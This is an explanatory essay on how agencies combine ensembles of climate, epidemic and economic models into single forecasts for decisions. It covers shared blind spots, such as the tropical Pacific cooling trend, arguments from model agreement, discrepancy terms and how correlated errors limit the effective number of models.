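# Combining many scientific models into one belief for decisions: how it fails in climate science, epidemiology and economics, and what follows for AI

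## What combining models is supposed to give a decision-maker

Scientists often have several models of the same system, and the models disagree. A model here is a set of equations, nearly always run on a computer, that represents a real system such as the atmosphere or an economy. An *ensemble* is a set of models, or of model runs, whose outputs people consider together. Model combination merges the models' outputs into one forecast, usually a probability distribution, that someone can act on. Governments use it to judge how much the climate will warm, health agencies to judge how many patients hospitals should expect next week, and central banks to judge where inflation is heading.

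A decision-maker, human or machine, hopes to get a *belief state* from an ensemble. A belief state is the full set of probabilities that the decision-maker holds about the outcomes that matter. It may be one number, such as the chance of a flood this year, or thousands.

### Where agencies combine models

Climate scientists combine models mainly through the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), in which research centres run the same experiments on their own models and put the results in a common archive. Katzenberger, Pérez-Carrasquilla and colleagues (2026) count over 84 models from at least 43 institutes in *Developing Guidelines for working with Multi-Model Ensembles in CMIP*. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, presented many results as multi-model averages in its 2001 report, and this is now its standard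 method. A climate model typically produces a value, such as degrees of warming by 2100, without a probability. Probabilities appear only when analysts treat the spread among the models as a measure of uncertainty.

Epidemic forecasters combine their forecasts through hubs. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has run one for influenza, FluSight, since 2013 and has supported another for COVID-19 since March 2020. According to CDC's *Behind the Model*, each team forecasts hospital admissions for the current week and the next three, and gives at least 23 quantiles for each forecast (values that the outcome has a stated chance of staying below). The hub then takes the median of all the submissions. In CDC's *COVID-19 Ensemble Forecasts* (2026), the combined forecast for the week ending April 18 was about 1,600 new admissions nationally, with a 95% interval from 910 to 3,000.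 Hospitals use such forecasts to plan staffing and schedule elective surgery.

Economists combine models to forecast the economy and to estimate the harm from carbon emissions. *Research-based models in monetary policy decision-making* (Bache, 2026), by the governor of Norges Bank, Norway's central bank, describes how the bank forecasts. Many statistical models forecast the coming quarters, and those with the best past forecasts get the most weight. The combined forecast feeds into NEMO, a bigger model of the Norwegian economy that forecasts three to four years ahead. Governments also combine *integrated assessment models*, which join a simple model of the climate to a model of the economy. In 2010 a US government group had to put a dollar value on the harm from a ton of carbon dioxide. According to the Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon's *Technical update of the social cost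 of carbon for regulatory impact analysis*, the group averaged the results of three such models, DICE, PAGE and FUND, at each of three discount rates, and added a fourth, higher figure from the upper tail of all three models' results.

### Why many models, and why one distribution

Agencies consult many models because nobody can show them which one to trust. The Bank of England keeps a range of tools because no single model provides definitive answers, according to Lloyd, Moreira and Zacek (2026) in *The second Macro Modelling for Monetary Policy Forum*. Roussos (2020), in *Policymaking under scientific uncertainty*, points out that a non-expert official has little basis for choosing a model when even the experts who built the competing models could not agree on which to trust. The number of models can be large. Risk Management Solutions, which sells hurricane models to insurers, averages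 13 models to estimate how often hurricanes will reach land over the next five years, and a Florida state commission assessed the whole industry with an ensemble of 972.

An insurer facing 13 models has to quote one premium. Roussos traces the demand for a single distribution to standard decision theory. The decision-maker lists the possible states of the world and gives each a probability. For each action, they multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add up the products, then take the action with the highest total. This calculation needs one probability per state. A narrow distribution also helps, because it makes one action stand out. But a distribution that is too narrow leaves out things that may well happen, and an action based on it can turn out badly. Much of the technical work on combining models is an attempt to make the distribution narrow enough to guide a choice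 without leaving out such outcomes.

Institutions do not always reduce their models to one number. Norges Bank's rate-setting committee uses NEMO's forecast of the policy rate as a starting point, but Bache reports that its members also ask what other explanations fit the data and how much the forecast changes under different assumptions. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) likewise recommends using multiple forecasts and being open about the uncertainty around the central one. A committee that weighs several models by discussion still has to choose one interest rate, so it combines them somehow, but formal methods at least leave a record of how the models were combined.

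### A flood wall

Suppose a town has estimates from three models of its river, which give the chance of a flood in any one year as 1%, 2% and 12%. A flood costs 100 (in some unit of money), and a wall that would prevent it costs 6 a year.

If the yearly chance of a flood is *p*, going without the wall costs 100 × *p* a year on average. The wall costs 6 whether or not there is a flood, so it is worth building when *p* is above 6%. The plain average of the three models is (1 + 2 + 12) / 3 = 5%. At 5%, the town expects to lose 5 a year without the wall, which is less than the wall costs, so it should not build. Whether that is the right answer depends on how the town counts its models and which decision rule it uses.

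A belief state is good enough to act on, or *decision-grade*, when the errors likely to remain in it would not lead to a much worse choice. The town's 5% is one percentage point below the threshold. If the true chance is 7%, leaving the wall unbuilt is a mistake that costs only 1 a year on average. If it is 12%, the mistake costs 6 a year, as much as the wall itself. The town therefore needs to know whether an error as large as the second is likely to remain after averaging. The standard also depends on which choice is being made. If the wall cost 30 a year, the same 5% would be decision-grade even if the 12% model might be right, because no model's estimate is near the new threshold.

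### What there is to be uncertain about

Even if the town knew that the chance *p* of a flood this year was exactly 2%, it could not say whether the river would flood. This is *chance variation*, and a better estimate of *p* would not remove it. *Parameter uncertainty* is uncertainty about the numbers in equations whose form the modeller accepts, such as how fast the soil upstream absorbs rain. *Structural uncertainty* is uncertainty about which equations or mechanisms a model should contain. For example, one model of the river may treat high tides and heavy rain as unrelated, while another has a single storm cause both. Changing the soil parameter cannot turn the first model into the second.

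Climate scientists use a different type of ensemble for each source of uncertainty. To see how much of the spread is natural variability, they run one model many times from slightly different starting states. To explore parameter uncertainty, they run one model with altered physical parameters, such as those for clouds. To explore structural uncertainty, they need a multi-model ensemble. The same division appears in climate economics. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) uses DICE as its example. The 2023 version of DICE replaced the 2016 version's climate equations with a different set, which has four carbon reservoirs and two temperature boxes, so the structure itself was in doubt. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) varies the structure by using interchangeable modules for society, climate, emission cuts and damages.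 Each combination of modules is one "deep" alternative, within which the parameters vary in a "shallow" way.

Parameter uncertainty is much easier to explore than uncertainty about a model's equations. An analyst can draw new parameter values ten thousand times overnight and get a smooth distribution that looks complete but contains no information about whether the equations are right.

Statisticians call a model, or a set of models, *misspecified* when it cannot match the real process at any parameter values. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) distinguishes this from *ambiguity*, in which the decision-maker does not know which probability distribution in a set is correct but maintains that one of them is. Under misspecification, the truth may lie outside the set. A town that does not know whether to believe 1%, 2% or 12% faces ambiguity. If all three models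 ignore the ageing dam upstream, the town faces misspecification, and comparing the models with one another will not reveal the omission.

In August 2021 the Bank of England published an inflation projection that proved far too low. Its staff have since used one of their models to estimate how much of the error came from outside assumptions that did not hold. Lloyd and colleagues report that part of the error remains unexplained, and that misspecification is one possible reason. Bache says that in Norway over the same years, the models and the people using them were probably too influenced by the long period of low inflation before.

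Statisticians sort problems of this kind by where the truth stands in relation to the list of models. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2018), in *Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions*, give three cases, after an earlier textbook by Bernardo and Smith:

- *M-closed*: one of the candidate models is true, though nobody knows which.
- *M-complete*: the true model exists outside the list, and the analyst has it or a full belief about it, but works with the listed models because they are easier to compute or explain.
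- *M-open*: none of the candidates is true, and the analyst cannot write the true one down, for want of concepts, computing power, time or expertise.

*Frequentist Oracle Properties of Bayesian Stacking Estimators* (2024) notes that definitions of M-complete and M-open vary, and reserves M-open for processes that nobody can conceptualise. A wider definition, which also covers processes whose true model would be too expensive to develop, suits policy work better, because it makes little difference to the town why it cannot have the true model of its river.

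*Bayesian Aggregation* (2019) calls both the M-closed and M-complete cases simplifications of reality, and that applies to almost any policy problem. Katzenberger and colleagues describe every climate model as an imperfect attempt to represent many interacting processes, and Bache says that all models are simplifications. The labels matter in practice because a method of combining models may be optimal in the M-closed case and do something quite different in the M-open one. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (2020) starts with a decision-maker who takes several models seriously but fears that none of them is correct.

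### The case for combining

Combining still has the great merit of protecting the decision-maker from relying on a single bad model. Part of that protection is arithmetic. For any set of estimates, the squared error of their average equals the average of their squared errors minus the variance among them. In the flood example the variance is about 24.7 (in squared percentage points), so whatever the true chance is, the squared error of the average is lower by that much than the expected squared error of a model picked at random. The guarantee covers only this comparison. If the true chance is 1%, two of the three models are closer to it than the average is, and if it is 12%, a town relying on the average still builds no wall. Roussos accepts the argument as a reason to prefer the average to a random pick, but denies that it is a reason to look only at the average.

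The record of the epidemic hubs is more persuasive than the algebra because it shows how risky it can be to pick a single model. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* scored the teams' forecasts of weekly flu admissions against a baseline model. In the first season, only 6 of 23 models beat the baseline, so a health department choosing a model at random had about a one-in-four chance of beating it. The ensemble came second that season. In the next, 12 of 18 models beat the baseline and the ensemble came fifth. Some individual models beat the ensemble in each season, but CDC notes that it is difficult to tell in advance when one will.

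Katzenberger and colleagues report similar findings for climate, where the multi-model average has matched observed conditions better than individual models in numerous studies, partly because errors cancel. They also mention that having several models makes it possible to check them against each other. In one seasonal forecasting system, comparing the models exposed odd predictions of El Niño, which researchers traced to a previously unknown fault in the underlying data.

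A recent case from finance shows what can happen without this protection. The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of 147 central banks and supervisors, publishes climate scenarios for banks and regulators. In 2024 it adopted a new damage function, an equation that converts changes in temperature and rainfall into lost output, from a single study. NGFS (2024) reported that projected losses rose significantly. Critics then found that the study's results were sensitive to the removal of one country, Uzbekistan, whose economic data contained inaccuracies, and that the study may have understated its uncertainty. *Nature* published a retraction of the study on 3 December 2025. NGFS (2025) told users the same day and promised an updated method for the next scenarios, due at the end of 2026. The affected outputs listed by NGFS (2025) came from two quite different models, REMIND-MAgPIE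 and NiGEM, but using both did not help because their losses were calculated with the same damage function. Averaging several damage functions would have reduced the error but not removed it.

### The procedure, step by step

Combining models takes six steps. Analysts do not always take them separately or explicitly; those who use a plain average, for instance, take the second, third and fourth at once. Each step can go wrong in its own way, and a later step seldom corrects an earlier error.

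| Step | How it fails |
|---|---|
| 1. Choose the models | Every model on the list leaves out the same mechanism or relies on the same faulty data. |
| 2. Count the independent ones | Near-copies pass for separate evidence, and their agreement looks like confirmation. |
| 3. Weight them | Nearly all the weight goes to one wrong model, or the weights reward luck in a short record. |
| 4. Merge their distributions | The merging rule, more than the evidence, makes the result too narrow or too wide. |
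| 5. Test the result | The forecast does well in ordinary conditions and fails in the rare ones that matter most. |
| 6. Choose an action | One merged number hides a disagreement that should have changed the choice. |

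## Choosing the models and finding what they all leave out

Most model sets that agencies combine are made up of whatever models are available, with no overall design. CMIP collects results from research centres that have a climate model and the resources to run the experiments, and FluSight collects forecasts from teams that decide to enter. *The use of the multi-model ensemble in probabilistic climate projections* (Tebaldi and Knutti, 2007) calls such a set an *ensemble of opportunity*.

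The spread in an ensemble of opportunity does not measure uncertainty the way the spread of answers in an opinion poll does. A pollster draws people at random from a known population, so the variation among their answers shows how far the poll's average is likely to be from the population's. There is no such population of possible climate models. Each centre builds the best single model it can, and has little reason to submit a deliberately odd one to show how wrong the others might be. The spread may therefore be narrower than the real uncertainty, or wider if some of the models are poor.

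Adding models does not help if they all leave out the same process. The truth may then lie outside the range of their results, in which case no weighted average can reach it, because a weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest results. Climate scientists have studied one possible case in the Pacific in detail.

### Cooling that the models did not produce

The eastern tropical Pacific is cooler than the western part because cold water wells up there. This temperature contrast drives the Walker circulation, a loop of air that rises in the west and sinks in the east, and affects rainfall and storms far from the Pacific. In most climate models, the east warms faster than the west as greenhouse gases increase, so the contrast shrinks, but the observed contrast has grown since 1979. Lin and Watanabe (2026), in *North Atlantic influence reconciling model-observation discrepancy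 in the tropical Pacific warming pattern*, put the observed increase at 0.47°C over the 44 years to 2022, while the average of the models they studied shows a decrease of 0.05°C. The Southern Ocean, around Antarctica, cooled slightly over these decades but generally warmed in the models.

The real ocean can differ from a model's average by chance, because it has natural swings that last for decades. *Systematic climate model biases in the large-scale pattern of recent sea-surface temperature* (Wills, Dong and colleagues, 2022) allowed for this by using *large ensembles*, each made up of many runs of one model from slightly different starting states. The average of the runs shows the model's *forced response*, its reaction to outside influences such as greenhouse gases, and the spread shows how much natural variability it produces. If the model is right, the real ocean should look like one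 more run. The study used 16 models with 10 to 100 runs each, 598 in all, covering 1979 to 2020.

They searched for the combined pattern of sea temperature and air pressure that most distinguished the observations from the models. None of the 598 runs reproduced the observed trend in that pattern. Such a search will always find some difference, so they repeated it using differences among the model runs themselves. Natural variability alone produced a trend that large less than 4% of the time. Wills, Dong and colleagues' later poster on the same runs, *Systematic climate model biases in the large-scale pattern of sea-surface temperature*, used simpler measures. It reported that no run reproduced both the cooling of the Southern Ocean and the growing contrast across the Pacific.

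Runs that match the Pacific trend alone are also rare. Simpson, Shaw and colleagues (2025) looked at 495 simulations in *Confronting Earth System Model trends with observations*. Only one showed the contrast growing as much as it did in the average of their observational dataset, and only 20 exceeded the trend at the low end of that dataset's uncertainty range.

The number of matching runs depends on which reconstruction of past temperatures the analyst uses. Kang, Putrasahan and colleagues (2026), in *Km-scale coupled simulation and model–observation SST trend discrepancy*, compared 714 runs with several reconstructions for 1979 to 2014. With one reconstruction, virtually no run had both coolings at the observed strength. With two others, fewer than ten did. Anyone who had treated those runs as equally likely futures would have put the chance of what happened at just over 1% at most.

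### Wrong response or natural swing

The two main possible explanations for the cooling are that the models respond wrongly to greenhouse gases and other outside influences, and that the ocean went through a natural swing of a size the models seldom produce. The difference matters for planning because a natural swing should reverse, and the eastern Pacific should then start to warm as the models project. If the cooling is instead part of the response to human influence, it could last much longer, and regional forecasts for the next few decades could have the wrong sign.

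In *Major role for internal variability in tropical Pacific warming pattern over satellite era*, Xie and colleagues argued that the pattern owes much to a natural swing. In *Why the Pacific is Cooling in a Warming World*, Lee (2026) reports that a climate model reproduced the cooling when the observed winds were imposed on it. Lee attributes the winds mainly to natural variability and expects the cooling to end. The experiment is good evidence that the model's ocean reacts correctly to the winds, but it doesn't show why the winds strengthened. Wills, Dong and colleagues had made the same point about earlier experiments with imposed winds in the Southern Ocean, since a model can have the wrong winds either because it lacks part of the forced response or because it missed a natural swing.

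Most of the other work from 2026 points to an error in the forced response. *Internal Variability Insufficient to Explain Recent Equatorial Pacific Trends* (Planton, Vialard and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that the models have too little slow natural variability, partly because they seldom produce extreme El Niño events, in which the contrast across the Pacific nearly disappears. But correcting for this raised the share of simulations that matched the observed trend only from under 1% to about 5%. *CMIP6 models cannot capture long-term forced changes in the tropical Pacific* (Byrne, Seager and Smerdon, 2026) checked 337 runs against every period of at least 20 years between 1870 and 2024. The models that matched the long strengthening trends did so because excessive natural variability happened to outweigh a forced response in the wrong direction, so the match is no reason to trust their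 forecasts.

Lin and Watanabe found a possible source of the error that many models share. In observations, a warm phase of the North Atlantic accompanies a stronger contrast across the Pacific. The models reproduce the timing of the Atlantic's warm and cool phases well, but get their effect on the tropical Pacific wrong. When Lin and Watanabe replaced the models' pattern of this effect with the observed one, the average trend rose from -0.05°C to 0.29°C, closing about two-thirds of the gap between the models and the observations. Some improvement was expected because the observed pattern comes partly from the same decades.

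Statistical methods have not settled the question. Wills, Deser and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution of Pacific trend discrepancies*, compared methods that try to separate forced change from natural variability in a single history. The methods with the least noisy estimates attributed the discrepancies to natural variability, but they were trained on climate model output and picked up the models' biases. The noisier, less biased methods attributed the discrepancies to the forced response, and the team thinks these methods deserve more weight. *Disentangling Forced and Internal Climate Variability in Single Realizations* (2026) presents a method that points to natural variability, but acknowledges that its estimate of natural variability would include any forced response missing from the models.

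Both explanations may be partly right. Wills and DiNezio (2026) report in *Pacific Warming Pattern Discrepancy Linked to Spurious Rainband in Climate Models* that many models have a band of rain south of the equator that does not exist in reality. Models where this fault is smaller have both stronger natural swings and a forced response closer to the observed pattern. The Max Planck Institute for Meteorology's *Researchers Identify Three Phases of Climate Change in the Tropical Pacific* describes the cooling as a temporary phase of the response to carbon dioxide, followed by faster warming in the east. In that case, the models could be wrong about the coming decades but right about the next century.

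Kang and colleagues may have found one of the missing processes. They ran the ICON model with a grid of 5 km in the ocean and 10 km in the atmosphere, fine enough to represent ocean eddies, which are swirls a few tens of kilometres wide that standard climate models can only approximate. The run reproduced the cooling in both regions. Eddies carried less heat towards Antarctica, and the Southern Ocean cooled. Stronger winds then carried the cooling towards the equator, and low clouds off South America amplified it by reflecting more sunlight. This cloud effect is too weak in most standard models.

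This was a single run, and Kang and colleagues say they cannot yet confirm that ICON really differs from the standard models. ICON also makes the equatorial Pacific too cold, and seven earlier models with finer grids did not consistently do better than coarser ones. Still, forecasters can learn something from this run that they could not learn from another hundred runs of the standard models, because none of those models represents the eddies directly.

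### Good for some quantities and bad for others

The models that fail in the Pacific do well on many other measures. Simpson and colleagues reviewed the literature on 27 observed trends and rated how well the models reproduce each one.

| Rating | Trends | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Success: direction and size are right in most models | 10 | Global mean temperature, water vapour in the air, marine heatwaves |
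| Partial success: direction is right, size is doubtful | 7 | Arctic sea ice, rainfall contrast between wet and dry tropics |
| Discrepancy: models and observations disagree | 6 | Tropical Pacific pattern, Southern Ocean temperature, humidity in arid regions |
| Uncertain: the data, natural variability or the reasons for a match are in doubt | 4 | Southern Hemisphere storms, winter cooling in Eurasia |

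It is therefore more useful to judge the models' reliability for a particular decision than in general. A government setting a global emissions target depends on a quantity in the first row of the table, while a water agency planning for drought in an arid region may depend on one in the third. The same ensemble could be reliable enough for the first decision but not the second. Philosophers of science call a model's suitability for a particular use its *adequacy for purpose*.

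The ratings are provisional. Simpson and colleagues point out that a mismatch between models and observations can come from errors in the models' forced response or natural variability, but also from wrong inputs, faulty observations or a poor method of comparison. For example, researchers once thought the models were missing a rise in extreme winter cold in the Northern Hemisphere, but the rise disappeared when a later study accounted for changes in where and when people had taken measurements. Simpson and colleagues also warn that discrepancies are probably easier to publish than successes, and that anyone who checks enough variables, regions and periods will find some by chance.

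A model that matches an observed trend can also mislead. One study of an earlier generation of models found that simulations lost enough Arctic sea ice only when they warmed the whole planet too much. Even models that match the global temperature trend warm the tropical Pacific too much. An analyst should therefore also check the processes behind a trend before using a model to project it.

### The argument from agreement

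For most questions about the future there are no observations to check against, and people often rely on the fact that the models agree. The argument goes like this:

1. The models agree on a claim.
2. If the claim were false, the models would probably not all agree on it.
3. So the claim is probably true.

The first step needs a definition of agreement. For many of the maps in its latest assessment, the IPCC used a simple rule that counts agreement as high where at least 80% of the models show the same direction of change. Models that meet this standard can still differ greatly on the size of the change.

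Most of the weight rests on the next step. In terms of probability, the odds that the claim is true after we learn of the agreement are

odds after = odds before × P(agreement if the claim is true) / P(agreement if the claim is false).

Suppose a claim starts at even odds, and the models would agree on it with probability 0.9 if it were true. If they would agree with probability only 0.1 when it is false, their agreement raises the odds to 9 to 1, making the claim 90% likely. If they would agree with probability 0.7 when it is false, the claim is only 56% likely. The number of models matters only if having more of them lowers the probability that they agree on a false claim, and adding models that share code or assumptions does little to reduce it.

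The philosopher Wendy Parker examined this reasoning in *When Climate Models Agree* (2011) and argued that, for interesting claims about future climate, nobody had shown that models are much less likely to agree on a claim when it is false than when it is true. Modellers work with the same limited computing power, leave out the same poorly understood processes and learn from one another. Parker concluded only that agreement among the models of the time did not by itself justify much more confidence in the claims. Parker did not say that the claims were false or that no other evidence supported them.

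The Pacific is an example of how this can happen. Most models agree that greenhouse gases should already have weakened the contrast between west and east. They would probably still agree if that were false, because they share faults. Most have coarse oceans and weak cloud effects, many also have a misplaced rainband and the wrong link to the Atlantic, and standard models leave out meltwater from the Antarctic ice sheet. Their agreement was therefore weak evidence, even if Xie and colleagues turn out to be right about the cause of the cooling.

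Defenders of the argument reply that the evidence includes more than the number of models that agree. Elisabeth Lloyd, a philosopher of science, argued in *Model robustness as a confirmatory virtue* (2015) that climate models which reproduce past warming share a causal core, the effect of greenhouse gases on the flow of heat, and that separate physical evidence supports it. Agreement among models that differ in their other parts then shows that the result comes from the core. Her argument works well for global mean temperature, because the effect of carbon dioxide on radiation can be measured in a laboratory and, as Simpson and colleagues note, even the coarse models of the 1970s and 1980s predicted the rise. It works less well for the Pacific pattern, which depends on eddies, clouds and winds that the models represent poorly.

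Another reply gives analysts a test. Jonah Schupbach argued in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (2018) that a new result adds support when it rules out a rival explanation of the earlier agreement. Eric Winsberg applied this idea to climate science in *Philosophy and Climate Science* (2018). If critics suspect that models agree only because their grids are coarse, a fine-grid model that gives the same answer removes that suspicion, while a tenth coarse model would not. I think Parker's criticism still partly holds, because someone has to think of the rival explanation and build a model that tests it.

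### Can a small error in the equations ruin a forecast?

Even models that leave out nothing major have slightly wrong equations. In a chaotic system, a tiny error in the starting conditions grows until the forecast is useless (the butterfly effect). Forecasters deal with this by running the model from many starting conditions and reporting probabilities. The *hawkmoth effect* is the supposed counterpart for errors in the equations, and it is more worrying because varying the starting conditions does not protect against it.

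*Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (Frigg, Bradley and colleagues, 2014) illustrates the effect with fish in a pond. Let *x* be the population as a fraction of the maximum. The forecaster's model gives next period's population as *m* = 4*x*(1 − *x*). The true rule, in simplified form, is *m* − 0.02*m*(1 − *m*), so the model is never wrong by more than 0.005 in a single step. Starting from 0.3, the model gives 0.45 after eight steps and 0.04 after ten, while the true rule gives 0.35 both times. A forecaster who starts with a narrow range around 0.3 can therefore give high probability to the wrong outcomes. In the paper's story, someone who offers bets at the model's odds goes bankrupt.

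Frigg and colleagues concluded that models of this kind may not support the detailed probabilities that decision-makers want. They linked this problem to a lack of *structural stability*. A system is structurally stable if every sufficiently similar system behaves in the same way, in a precise mathematical sense, and many non-linear systems lack this property.

*An antidote for hawkmoths* (Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg, 2019) replies that a lack of structural stability proves much less than the fish example suggests. It means only that at least one very similar system behaves differently. Most similar systems may not, and those that do may diverge slowly or only in ways that don't matter to a forecaster. The fish example also uses a single pair of equations, so it cannot show how common the problem is.

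In the fish example, the difference between the two rules depends on the quantity being forecast. They soon give different populations for a given period, but their long-run averages differ by only about 0.0025. Climate projections mostly concern averages over decades, so they are more like forecasts of the long-run average than of the population in a given period. Frigg and Smith replied in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths* (2022) that their claim was that, if a model is structurally unstable, errors in its equations limit the probabilities it can provide.

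Nabergall and colleagues are right that no theorem discredits climate models as a group. But a decision-maker needs evidence that the quantity they care about is insensitive to the equations, and can get it by changing the equations and checking whether the result holds. Global mean temperature has passed this test over several generations of models, but trends in the eastern Pacific have not.

### Adding a term for what is missing

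If every model may be wrong in the same way, an analyst can include the error in the calculation. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian calibration of computer models*, proposed the standard method. In its simplest form,

reality = model + discrepancy,

and each observation equals reality plus measurement error. The *discrepancy* is an unknown function that describes how far the model would be from reality even with its best parameter values. The analyst gives it a probability distribution, usually one that favours smooth curves, and estimates it together with the model's parameters. The resulting forecast can lie outside the range of the models, which no weighted average can do.

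The data constrain only the sum of the model's output and the discrepancy, which makes the two hard to separate. If the observed value is 10, the model may contribute 9 and the discrepancy 1, or the model 6 and the discrepancy 4. Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan (2014) demonstrated this problem in *Learning about physical parameters*, with an imaginary machine that turns effort into work. Its true efficiency is 0.65, but the model ignores friction, which reduces output at higher effort. Without a discrepancy term, the estimated efficiency settles near 0.57, and more data only make the analyst more certain of the wrong value. With a very flexible discrepancy term, the estimate is less overconfident but imprecise, and forecasts beyond the observed range are still poor. The results improved when the analysts added known facts about the machine, such as that zero effort produces zero work and that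 losses grow with effort.

The Pacific has the same problem on a larger scale. The observed trend is 0.47°C and the models' average is -0.05°C, a gap of 0.52°C. The gap could come from a natural swing or from an error in the models' forced response, and only the error would carry over into the forecast. Because there is only one observed history, the temperature record alone cannot show how much each contributes. Researchers need other evidence, such as measurements of clouds and eddies.

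UK climate scientists have used a discrepancy term in official projections. Sexton, Murphy and colleagues (2012), in *Multivariate probabilistic projections using imperfect climate models*, estimated the discrepancy of one model by treating other centres' models as if they were the real climate. This widens the forecast to account for known differences between models, but not for an error that all of them share.

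The town with the flood wall could try the same approach. If the ageing dam that its models ignore adds 1.5 percentage points to their 5% average, the total is 6.5%, which is above the 6% threshold, and the town should build the wall (assuming it would also hold back a flood from the dam). Forty years of records without a dam failure would not rule this out, because a dam with a 1.5% risk of failure each year has about a 55% chance of lasting that long. The town would learn more by sending an engineer to inspect the dam.

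## Counting how many independent models there are

If the engineer finds the dam sound, the town is left with its three models and their estimates of 1%, 2% and 12%. A plain average treats them as three separate pieces of evidence. If one team wrote the first two models from the same code and rainfall records, the town has closer to two. The same doubt applies to most ensembles, because climate centres share code and epidemic forecasters share data.

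One way to count independent models starts with their errors. *Error correlation* measures how much two models err in the same direction on the same cases. At 0, one model's error doesn't help predict the other's, and at 1, their errors rise and fall together exactly.

### How correlation limits an average

Take *N* equally good models. Each model's error averages zero over many cases and has variance *s*², and each pair of models has error correlation *r*. The error of the plain average is the sum of the *N* errors divided by *N*. The variance of that sum has *N* terms of *s*², one for each model, and *N*(*N* − 1) terms of *rs*², two for each pair. Dividing by *N*² gives

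variance of the average = *s*²[*r* + (1 − *r*)/*N*].

Adding models shrinks only the part divided by *N*. The other part, *s*²*r*, stays the same however many models join.

If the errors were independent, *n* models would give a variance of *s*²/*n*. Setting this equal to the expression above and solving for *n* gives the *effective number of models*, which is the number of independent models that would give an equally precise average:

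effective number = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*).

As *N* grows, the effective number approaches 1/*r* and never passes it.

| Error correlation | 5 models count as | 28 models count as | 1,000 models count as | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 28 | 1,000 | none |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 7.6 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

At a correlation of 0.6, five models count as 1.5 independent ones, and another 995 add only 0.2. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) derives limits of this kind for information sources in general, so the arithmetic also applies to human experts who read the same papers, or language models trained on much the same text. Similarly, the average of climate models stops improving after 10 or 15 of them, according to *Model Independence Day*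 (Gavin, 2018).

The formula assumes that the models are unbiased. If they all share a bias *b*, the expected squared error of the average is

*b*² + *s*²[*r* + (1 − *r*)/*N*],

and averaging does nothing to *b*². The usual correlation coefficient does not detect a constant bias either, because its calculation first subtracts each model's average error. A set of models can show no error correlation at all and still be wrong by the same amount.

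### The US COVID-19 forecasts

Dudley and Eisenberg (2026), in *Not All Accuracy Is Equal*, measured how strongly errors were correlated between models in the US COVID-19 hub. They used forecasts of weekly cases from July 2020 to December 2022 and compared each pair of models that had at least a year of forecasts in common. The average correlation was about 0.60. Within groups, it averaged 0.82 when they sorted the models into three groups and 0.91 with four. Many pairs had correlations above 0.95. When they loosened the entry rules to admit 58 models and allowed 20 groups, one group still held 14 models, with an average correlation of 0.86.

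*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer et al., 2022) scored 28 models' forecasts of weekly deaths from April 2020 to October 2021. The models had similar inputs. All but four used past case counts, while only ten used data on hospital admissions and nine used data on people's movements. Seven assumed that social distancing and other behaviour would change during the forecast period.

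At a correlation of 0.60, 28 models count as 28 / (1 + 27 × 0.60), or about 1.6. The formula can also predict how accurate the ensemble should have been. Cramer and colleagues expressed each model's average absolute error as a fraction of the error of a baseline, which assumes that next week's deaths will equal last week's. The median model scored 0.87, so its errors were 13% smaller than the baseline's. Absolute error grows with the square root of the variance (if the errors keep the same shape of distribution), so the ensemble should score about

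0.87 × √(0.60 + 0.40/28) = 0.68.

It actually scored 0.66, and the best single model scored 0.67.

The agreement is closer than the method justifies. The correlation comes from forecasts of cases and the errors from forecasts of deaths, which follow cases by some weeks and are probably easier to predict. The 28 models also include the baseline and the ensemble itself, though leaving them out does not change the median. More seriously, the models were far from equally good. Two had more than twice the baseline's error, and the mean score of the 26 individual models was 1.02. Starting from this mean, the formula predicts an ensemble score of 0.80. One reason to prefer the lower prediction is that the hub used a median, which limits the influence of very bad forecasts.

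Calculating the error correlation from the scores of the death forecasts avoids the mismatch between cases and deaths. If the models were unbiased, an ensemble score of 0.66 and a typical model score of 0.87 imply a correlation of about 0.56. A shared bias would produce the same scores with a lower correlation, so the scores alone are not enough to distinguish shared bias from correlated errors.

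Dudley and Eisenberg miscalculate the score of an ideal ensemble. They imagine 28 unbiased, uncorrelated models that each score 0.95, and divide by 28 to get an ensemble score of 0.03. Dividing by 28 is right for the variance, but absolute error falls only with the square root of the number of models. The ideal score is therefore 0.95/√28, or 0.18, which is an improvement of 82% over the baseline instead of 97%. Their main conclusion still holds, because 0.66 is also far above 0.18.

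An ensemble can be useful even when its effective number of models is low. Nine of the 26 individual models had larger errors than the baseline, and the ensemble was the only model that beat the baseline in every location. Averaging cancelled little of the error that the good models shared, so the ensemble's advantage came mostly from avoiding the bad models.

### Good models also err together

Even 0.18 was unattainable, because all the models forecast the same outcome, and chance variation in that outcome contributes to every model's error. *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles* (Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues, 2019) reviews two earlier papers which argue that the error correlation between independent climate simulations should be 0.5, not zero.

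To see why, suppose that a perfect climate model and the real climate both vary by chance around the same underlying trend, each with variance *v*. The model's error is the difference between its own chance variation and the real climate's, so its variance is 2*v*. Two such models have separate chance variations, but the real climate's variation enters both errors, so the errors have a covariance of *v* and a correlation of *v*/(2*v*) = 0.5. By the formula, any number of these perfect models would count as at most two.

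Forecasters who report a central estimate, as the epidemic teams do, can have even more highly correlated errors. If two teams both gave the best possible estimate every week, they would miss by the same amount and their errors would have a correlation of 1. The effective number therefore measures how much averaging improves precision, not how many separate ideas the modellers had, and a low number does not prove that they copied one another.

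An analyst can look for a pattern in the models' errors to tell a shared fault from shared bad luck. In the waves they examined, Cramer and colleagues found that the models generally forecast too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling. Chance alone would not make the errors follow the direction of the epidemic, so at least part of the correlation came from a weakness the models had in common.

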